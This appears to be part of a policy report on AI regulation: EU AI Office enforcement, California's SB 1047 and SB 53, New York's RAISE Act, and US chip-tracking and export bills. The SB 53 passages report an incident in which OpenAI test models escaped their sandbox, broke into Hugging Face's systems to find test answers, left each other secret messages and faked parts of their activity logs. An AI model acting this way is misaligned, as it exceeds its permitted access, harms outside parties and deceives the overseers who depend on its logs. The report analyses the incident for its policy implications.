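Staffing is a weaker point. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who drafted the security chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. They wrote the chapter assuming it would cover only 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier for providers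 to contest their classification. Otherwise, a small team could spend much of its time on models far from the frontier.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with the most capable models got additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which contains the Act's cybersecurity requirement. The office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. The experts had recommended a dedicated whistleblower channel a year earlier, and it is one of the few requests in this case that officials visibly carried out.

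An incident in July had already raised doubts about how much the office knew. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post. The code's security chapter lists sandboxes as a way to stop a model from copying itself out. An attack on someone else's computers, in which the model's own weights stay where they are, fits better under the code's separate provisions on cyberattacks and loss of control.

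By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The questioning does not mean that either company broke the law. In the same weeks, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, so advocates who had argued over the wording of the code were now trying to get officials to use it.

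### The missing standard

The experts described the code as a possible bridge to a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write to support an EU law. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the AI Act relies heavily on such standards. For general-purpose models, the code was still standing in for one in December 2026. That month, Mätzler said providers could sign the code or comply with its three chapters in another way, and didn't mention a standard.

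The Act also has cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that affect people's access to jobs or credit. CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for these requirements, and ETSI's new AI security standard doesn't replace their work. EU legislators have postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives the standards bodies more time, but it means suppliers of high-risk systems have no binding cybersecurity duty under the Act until those dates.

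Advocates who want the rules for frontier models to again specify a minimum level of attacker that companies must defend against could press for one in a future standard, though companies that can spare engineers to work on the standard would have an advantage there. They could also try to change the code itself, which the experts recommended reviewing about every two years with input from independent specialists. If the Commission follows that schedule, the first review will fall around July 2027, after the AI Office has read the security goals that companies set for themselves.

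## State laws on frontier AI in California and New York

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required frontier developers to protect their models against theft, including by sophisticated and well-resourced attackers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which mainly requires the largest developers to publish their own safety policies and follow them.

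SB 1047 and SB 53 both cover models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. SB 1047 applied only if that computing power cost more than $100 million. SB 53 puts most of its duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

### What each bill required

The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text as passed, and GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the enacted law.

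| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Reasonable protections before training starts, appropriate to the risk | Publish and follow a description of how the company secures unreleased weights |
| Shutting a model down | Be able to stop training and every copy the developer controls | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | Describe the company's approach to using outside assessors |
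| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including thefts of weights that raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, including thefts of weights only if they cause death or injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical harms | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

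SB 1047's penalty for a model that cost $500 million in computing power to train could have reached $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. The state could have sought it only if the violation had caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off.

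SB 53 imposes some duties of its own. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They may not make materially false statements about those risks or about whether they follow their policies.

### From precautions to a published policy

SB 1047 also let each developer write its own safety protocol, but the bill set the standard that the protocol had to meet. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An auditor would check compliance each year, and a court could compare the protocol with those of other developers.

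Under SB 53, a developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights. The developer decides what to promise in its framework, but the law makes those promises enforceable.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to recommend an approach. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 along the lines of the group's report, which had urged the state to "trust, but verify", according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The group's influence is unusually well documented because the legislature cites both the group and its report in the findings at the start of SB 53.

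An earlier draft of SB 53 included more verification. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that the draft required yearly independent audits from 2030 and a protocol that described testing procedures "in specific detail". Legislators later removed both requirements.

Late amendments weakened the bill further. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and redefined some incidents to count only if they cause actual harm. In July, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) had given the theft of sensitive technical details as an example of what companies would have to report.

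*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. The legislative documents don't record who asked for each change. Wiener gave a more direct explanation in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, saying he had worked hard with the governor on a bill "that he would sign". Newsom had already vetoed one bill, which gave him a lot of control over the text.

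### Sponsors and opponents

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author. A sponsor is usually an outside group that proposed the bill or helped to draft it, and then works to get it passed by finding witnesses, recruiting supporters and negotiating amendments. (In New York and in Congress, "sponsor" means the legislator.)

The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode. For SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis written for the Senate's final vote, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project under the heading "Source". This is better evidence than ARI could offer for its part in the 2026 defence act, because the legislature recorded the groups' role. The listing doesn't show that the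 groups controlled the outcome, and the late amendments suggest they didn't.

AI company staff also had some effect on the debate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of SB 1047, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), with a passage from the open letter that current and former employees had published two weeks earlier.

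Opponents of SB 1047 said it regulated dangers nobody had seen. Eight members of Congress from California told Newsom in a letter that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them science fiction, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Opponents also argued that Congress should set the rules. Representative Ro Khanna, who signed the letter, still held that view in 2026 and did not regret opposing the bill.

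Newsom gave a different reason in his veto message, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. That is a fair criticism of any computing threshold, since a smaller model can also be dangerous. But it doesn't explain why he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. The bills differ much more in what they require of companies than in which models they cover.

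### Which companies changed position

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047. In 2025 its policy chief, Chris Lehane, argued against state-by-state rules, saying they cause friction and duplication. In August 2026, a month after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI may have learned from the incident, or it may have expected tougher rules anyway and wanted to help write them. It can also afford compliance costs that would hurt a smaller rival.

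Anthropic's position shifted less. In 2024 it asked for changes to SB 1047, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Meta had opposed SB 1047, but a spokesperson told TechCrunch, in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, that SB 53 was a step towards balanced regulation.

SB 53 was easier for these companies to accept because they were already doing much of what it required. Senator Scott Wiener said the bill put their voluntary commitments into law to create a level playing field. A developer that already publishes a safety policy gains if its competitors have to publish one too. Anthropic's support is therefore weak evidence that SB 53 would make Anthropic's own models more secure.

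### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, who wrote the bill, borrowed heavily from California's SB 1047. Its definition of a safety incident, quoted in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, repeats the California bill's list of incidents almost word for word, including "escape of the model weights". The bill would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

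Technology companies lobbied for changes to the bill while it was on Governor Kathy Hochul's desk. Rather than veto it, she signed it in December 2025 after the legislature promised to amend it. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) explains that this process is known as a chapter amendment and that Hochul has often used it. Bores and Gounardes accepted the changes, and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the agreed version. AI investors later spent money to defeat Bores's campaign for Congress.

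The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the original provisions with a version of SB 53. New York's legislators even copied California's hope that AI will help with "wildfire forecasting and prevention" into the opening findings. The act drops the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A theft of weights now counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, as in California.

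Gounardes and Bores kept some provisions that go further than SB 53. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The developers will also fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White call some of these differences a marked departure from the California law.

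Advocates may benefit most from the office's power to write rules, including extra reporting requirements, because they can ask the office for changes without another bill. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois has adopted a similar framework. Copying a law gives companies consistent rules but also spreads the law's weaknesses. For example, the narrow definition of theft began as a late amendment in California and is now law in New York.

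### What a developer must do after a theft

Suppose a large developer finds out at 9 a.m. on a Monday that someone has copied the weights of an unreleased model, but nobody has been hurt. The training computation cost $500 million, and the model is unusually good at finding software flaws.

Under SB 1047, the developer would have needed reasonable protections before it started training. The theft would have counted as a safety incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, which is likely for a model that could help attack power stations or hospitals. The developer would have had until 9 a.m. on Thursday to tell the attorney general. If its protections had been unreasonable, the state could have sought up to $50 million, although the developer might have disputed whether copying weights is theft of property. The shutdown requirement would not have helped, because it covered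 only copies the developer controlled.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish how it secures unreleased model weights, but the developer doesn't have to report a theft of those weights if no one has been hurt as a result. If the thief later uses the model to attack a hospital and a patient dies, the theft becomes a "critical safety incident", and the developer must report it within 15 days of discovering the connection. The law also sets a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death, but this does little in cases of theft, because a theft doesn't count as an incident until it has hurt someone.

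The state could fine the developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, for example by letting staff keep weights on laptops after promising not to. If the developer had promised very little in the framework, there might be no violation.

A security engineer whose job covers such incidents could report the theft to the attorney general and be protected from retaliation, if they had reasonable cause to believe it created a catastrophic risk. A researcher in another team who noticed the theft would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations, and the theft itself might not count as a violation under SB 53. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection.

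The New York legislature's original bill, like SB 1047, would have required a report within 72 hours. The final RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires no report unless someone has been hurt. The federal bill that Gillibrand introduced in June 2026 would go much further by requiring the Pentagon's suppliers to report even some attempted thefts.

### What SB 53 has produced so far

Developers have published frameworks under SB 53. Anthropic released its own in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Publishing them was not in itself a large change, since the legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers were already publishing such policies. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

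The first serious test of incident reporting was an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had turned off the safety filters on several models to measure how well they could hack. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the internet, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

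The official was plainly right about the parts of the definition that require a death or injury. The part about deception is more debatable. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". An outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, found that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so a court might not apply the exception. The findings came out after the hearing, so the official may not have known about the faked logs.

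Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. This is plausible, because the bill counted a model's unrequested actions and failures of technical controls as incidents if they raised the risk of critical harm. It is harder to know whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that mandatory audits could have been under way by then, but Encode sponsored the bill and has an interest in saying so.

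The investigation does support Calvin's argument about audits. OpenAI let the investigators examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had a legal right to unredacted material and a duty to assess the company's compliance.

The public will learn little from the state's own records. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and combined form. The summaries of risks from internal models stay confidential.

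Enforcement has come from the attorney general, Rob Bonta. He opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and then subpoenaed details of its security, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued the company on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) describes the central allegation as a lack of safeguards. That allegation is closer to the duty in SB 1047 than to anything in SB 53, which doesn't require a developer to have any particular safeguard unless its own framework promises one.

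### Does disclosure make models more secure?

The best case for disclosure is that legislators don't yet know which precautions work. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. They argue that SB 53 can produce the evidence for better rules later. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic, so the report partly defends its contributors' own idea. But the dilemma is real, because RAND's experts disagreed fundamentally about what it takes to stop a capable state from stealing model weights, and a court applying SB 1047 would have had to decide what was "reasonable" without any agreed standard.

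Disclosure can also affect companies that would prefer to do less. Before SB 53, a developer could quietly abandon a safety policy. Now a large developer must publish any important change within 30 days and justify it, and can be fined for breaking a policy that is still in force. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that published policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care in lawsuits. If several developers describe strong protections for their model weights, one with much weaker protections will find it harder to defend itself in court after its weights are stolen.

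The objection is that each company still sets its own standard, and SB 53 gives it a reason to set a low one. An investigator can check whether a developer kept a promise to store weights in only two buildings with a hardware limit on outgoing data, but it is very hard to prove that a developer broke a promise to take "appropriate measures", so a company that publishes specific commitments takes on more legal risk. Companies can also weaken their commitments later. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain danger points.

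The penalty does little to change this. The maximum fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold that defines a large developer. Transformer adds that the state would probably learn of a violation only if an insider reported it, and late amendments reduced the number of insiders with special protection.

Weight security is especially difficult for a disclosure law to address. Customers and researchers can test whether a released model behaves as the developer says, but they can't inspect the network where an unreleased one is stored. Developers may redact details to protect their cybersecurity, and often should, since those details would help a thief. They need not report a theft to the state if nobody is hurt. Disclosure probably makes companies apply the protections they have already chosen more consistently, but there is little reason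 to expect it to make a reluctant company protect its weights much better.

Newsom now takes a similar view of the law's limits. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on independent verification and emergency shutdowns, and they reported in November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards. The recommendations also include compulsory independent testing and a state power to order an immediate shutdown. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included yearly audits and a shutdown requirement. The new proposals are stronger in some respects, because SB 1047 let developers define when they would shut a model down.

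These are only recommendations. California has also passed SB 813, which creates state-approved organisations to assess AI models. Developers don't have to hire one, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, but those that do can use the assessment as evidence in their favour if they are sued.

On 7 December legislators introduced several bills that would go beyond SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) comments on two of them in *RTFB* and says that AB 1, by Bauer-Kahan, would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. SB 27, by state senator Josh Becker, would set minimum spending on safety and security and limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so developers will keep setting their own standards through 2027 unless legislators pass one of the bills as an urgent measure, which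 takes a two-thirds vote.

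## Proposals to track and restrict AI chips

The laws in California and New York regulate the companies that train advanced models. Some advocates would rather control the chips that the models run on. Chips can't be copied the way a thief can copy model weights in minutes, and training an advanced model takes thousands of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips of the relevant generations in 2023. Governments can therefore count chips and license their sale in a way they can't with software. Confidential computing hardware in chips can also help protect the weights of a running model, and IFP, a Washington think tank, told the White House in 2025 that the same hardware could support chip tracking.

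The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In 2023 it extended the restrictions to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. It later relaxed some of them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, may now sell its H200 chips to China case by case, but not its newer Blackwell chips. On 16 November 2026 BIS tightened the rules again. According to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and Chinese companies may not rent large numbers of chips they are barred from buying.

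### The Chip Security Act

BIS can refuse a licence, but it knows little about where a chip goes after a legal sale. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to change that, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that exporters would have to equip advanced chips with "chip security mechanisms" and report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with them.

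The original bill gave companies 180 days to comply. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. That version also lets the department choose the method. Either a signal from the chip or periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify.

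The idea of locating chips by signal delay came from research institutes. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) compared several methods in *Location Verification for AI Chips* and judged this one the most promising. Campaigners on both the left and the right then took up the bill. The Center for AI Safety promoted it as a way to keep chips from foreign adversaries. The Heritage Foundation supported location checks from a conservative position in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, and approved of letting companies choose how to do them. GeoComply, which sells location technology and would presumably like to supply some of the tracking, published a report in favour of it with the American Security Fund, *The Chip Security Act*.

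### How a delay reveals a location

Each advanced AI chip already contains a unique secret key, which it uses to prove its identity. To check where a chip is, a "landmark" server at a known location sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

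No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so the chip can be no further away than light travels in half the delay.

Suppose a customer in Johor, in southern Malaysia, buys a chip, and a landmark server is across the border in Singapore. If the signed reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, roughly 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China. A second server in another city would give another circle, and the chip has to be where the two overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining several servers this way.

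GPS would locate chips more precisely than measuring network delay, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Delay measurements are precise enough for export controls, which usually depend on which country a chip is in rather than which building.

IAPS originally estimated that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) later estimated in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the firmware alone would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher estimate is very little for a company of Nvidia's size.

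### What the method can't show

A fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, but a slow one could come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a slow network. If the reply in the example took 20 milliseconds, the chip could still be in Johor, or it could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes southern China. Officials would have to investigate such cases, and they would need enough servers nearby to keep them rare.

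A distant chip could also wrongly appear close. Signals in real networks travel well below the speed of light, so a regulator may be tempted to assume a lower speed and draw a smaller circle, which a smuggler with an unusually direct fibre line could exploit. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an attacker who took over a landmark server could falsify the measurements. If someone extracted a chip's secret key, another device could presumably answer in its place. IFP noted in 2025 that leading chips were very vulnerable to invasive physical attacks.

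A chip in a crate can't respond to a location check, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that smuggling typically happens in transit, often through a shell company in a third country that relabels the chips and then disappears. Location verification would show only that a chip had failed to check in. By then the chip might be running in China on a network with no outside connection.

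Nor does a location identify the user. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia over the internet, every reply will come from Malaysia.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concluded in September 2026 that location checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that their shortcomings had received too little attention. It recommended backing them up with physical inspections. It also recommended that one body keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, since a chip may change hands several times. Under its proposal, a certified third party would run the servers, because otherwise the company reporting on missing chips could be the one that sold them.

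Avellar and Grunewald rated the alternatives too.

| Method | Their rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed replies to landmark servers | High | Works only once the chip is installed and connected |
| On-site inspection | High | Expensive, and customers can stage it |
| Recalling random chips at short notice | High | Needs a register of owners, and trained staff to receive the chips |
| Video inspection | Medium | AI can fake the video |

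Under the third method, mail-in checks, an owner might have 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a US embassy. CSET considered signals more robust than mail-in checks, and rated signals and physical inspections the most feasible methods. But it advised regulators to let companies choose a method at first, and to decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one.

In a 2026 criminal case, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. A signal that required chips to sign a random number would have exposed the dummy servers, which can't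 do this. But if the Commerce Department allowed it, a company could instead comply with the Chip Security Act through periodic audits, which are much easier to prepare for than surprise visits.

### Nvidia's case against tracking

Nvidia's public position was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argued that such features would create vulnerabilities and make foreign customers distrust American chips. Chinese authorities had already questioned the security of its products.

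Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. This overstates the quoted clause, which only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring them. The clause does still answer the claim that Congress was ordering Nvidia to build one. Measuring a delay doesn't expose the data a chip is processing or let anyone turn the chip off.

The worry about vulnerabilities has more merit than this exchange suggests. Any new channel into a chip's firmware can have flaws, and spies would want a database of where every advanced American chip is. These risks seem manageable, since the chips already prove their identity to outsiders for other purposes.

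The trade associations focused on cost and feasibility. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the tracking requirements were "burdensome" and asked for a technical review first. In March 2026 the association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Some critics pointed out that major chip design changes take two or three years.

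This objection now looks weak. Researchers had already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, using software rather than a new chip design. Nvidia then built an optional service that uses communication delays to locate chips. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. But the optional service is public, so the dispute was over whether the government should make tracking compulsory.

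The concern about foreign rivals is harder to settle. If buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia see American chips as surveillance devices, some may turn to China's Huawei. Transformer argues that Huawei remains far behind in quality and scale, which gives buyers a strong reason to accept tracking. That gap may narrow, because China was reportedly trying to triple its production of AI chips. But China has good reason to develop its own chips whether or not Nvidia's chips report their location.

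Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location checks are useful only if the US government wants to keep chips from China. In 2025 it was relaxing its controls, and even perfect tracking would not stop sales it had approved.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act addressed those legal sales. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed it in 2025 with support from the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. Before selling restricted chips to a buyer in China or another country of concern, a company would have to certify that it had given American customers the first chance to buy them.

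Suppose a company can make 100,000 chips in a quarter, American customers order 90,000, and a Chinese customer wants 20,000. The company could sell the Chinese customer only the remaining 10,000. If American orders rose to 100,000, it could sell that customer none. The bill therefore restricted exports most when chips were scarce and very little when they were plentiful.

ARI campaigned for the bill. Microsoft supported it publicly, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud business had told Senate staff that it also supported the bill. Both companies buy enormous numbers of AI chips and would have been able to buy them ahead of their Chinese competitors, so their support is weak evidence that the bill would improve security.

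Nvidia said it never made American customers wait so that it could serve foreign ones, and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that didn't exist. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that the bill would hurt the United States more than the Biden administration's worldwide limits on chip exports, which the Trump administration had dropped. White House officials also urged Congress to reject the bill.

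Supporters replied that the certificate would cost Nvidia almost nothing if no American customer was waiting. This is persuasive for existing orders but less so for future ones, because a company that signs a contract to deliver chips in a year can't be sure what Americans will order in the meantime. Nvidia also argued that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But the same chips help those developers train competing models, and the two effects are hard to compare.

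Of the two bills, the GAIN AI Act had the weaker connection to security, because it would not have helped find smuggled chips or protect models from theft. The argument for it was that the United States is safer when more of the world's computing power is in the country.

The Senate put the GAIN AI Act in its version of the 2026 defence act, but the final text, released in December 2025, included neither it nor the Chip Security Act. The day after the text came out, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. When the Commerce Department set the terms in January 2026, it required exporters to show that the sales would not leave American customers short. This requirement is close to the central idea of the GAIN AI Act, and it came after months of public argument about the bill. The similarity could be a coincidence, since any official defending sales to China would want an answer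 to the charge that they left Americans short of chips.

### What is known about smuggling

There was already a fair amount of evidence that AI chips were being diverted when Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The New York Times had found vendors openly selling restricted Nvidia chips at a market in Shenzhen. The Financial Times had traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that reached China in three months. Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a case reportedly linked to chips for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. American officials were worried enough about diversion to hide tracking devices in some shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, according to a Reuters report summarised in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025).

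By September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, had mapped several active smuggling routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia. CSET called it "indisputable" that chips were reaching unauthorised countries, but said the volume was unknown. Nobody can say confidently what share of China's computing power comes from smuggled chips.

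The most damaging case for Nvidia involved Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. McGuire, a former National Security Council official who supports stricter controls, describes the case using reporting by the New York Times. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership moved to a new Singapore company and three weeks after the United States tightened its rules on Chinese firms. It had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It then secured a large commitment from Alibaba, a Chinese company, and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Sellers didn't need a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

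In November 2026 the press revealed Huang's past relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accused the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denied.

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that he told its chairman, Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. According to McGuire, Huang said he had probably learned of possible smuggling around 2025, the year of his denial, and that he hadn't known Megaspeed was diverting chips. Senators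 repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received but did not get a number.

The testimony established that smuggling happens, but not whether Nvidia broke the law. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that senators signalled their investigation would continue and raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia board members. Under current rules, Nvidia generally isn't liable for what resellers do unless it knows they plan to divert the chips. But it must ask questions when it sees warning signs, so whether it broke the law depends largely on what its staff noticed about Megaspeed.

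Location checks might have flagged any Megaspeed chips that moved to China, but not those that stayed in South-East Asia and were used by Chinese customers. For those, officials needed to know who owned the company and who was renting its computers.

### The 2027 defence act, and what changed minds

On the day of Huang's testimony, Scott agreed to add three chip bills to the 2027 defence act. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval needed. The text released on 8 December included the Chip Security Act (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). The GAIN AI Act was not among the three bills. Banks had moved on to the AI Overwatch Act, which bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, even if no American wants them. The third bill, the MATCH Act, covers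 chipmaking equipment. The House still had to vote on the package, which Shepardson and Freifeld expected as early as the same week (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

They reported that the chip measures "gained momentum" after the revelations about Huang. That is surely true, but the scandal can't explain the support the bills already had. The Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously passed the Chip Security Act in March, months before the scandal. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) was already reporting a move to put the same three bills into the defence act.

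Earlier smuggling cases probably explain more of the support for Cotton's bill than the technical work does. Cotton introduced it after a run of such cases, and legislators who know little about firmware can understand chips being sold at a market stall in Shenzhen. The technical work seems to have helped by giving legislators something specific to vote for and an answer when industry called it infeasible. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan also directed officials to "explore" location verification. IFP had raised the idea in its submission that year, but Cotton's bill had already made it well known by the time the plan came out.

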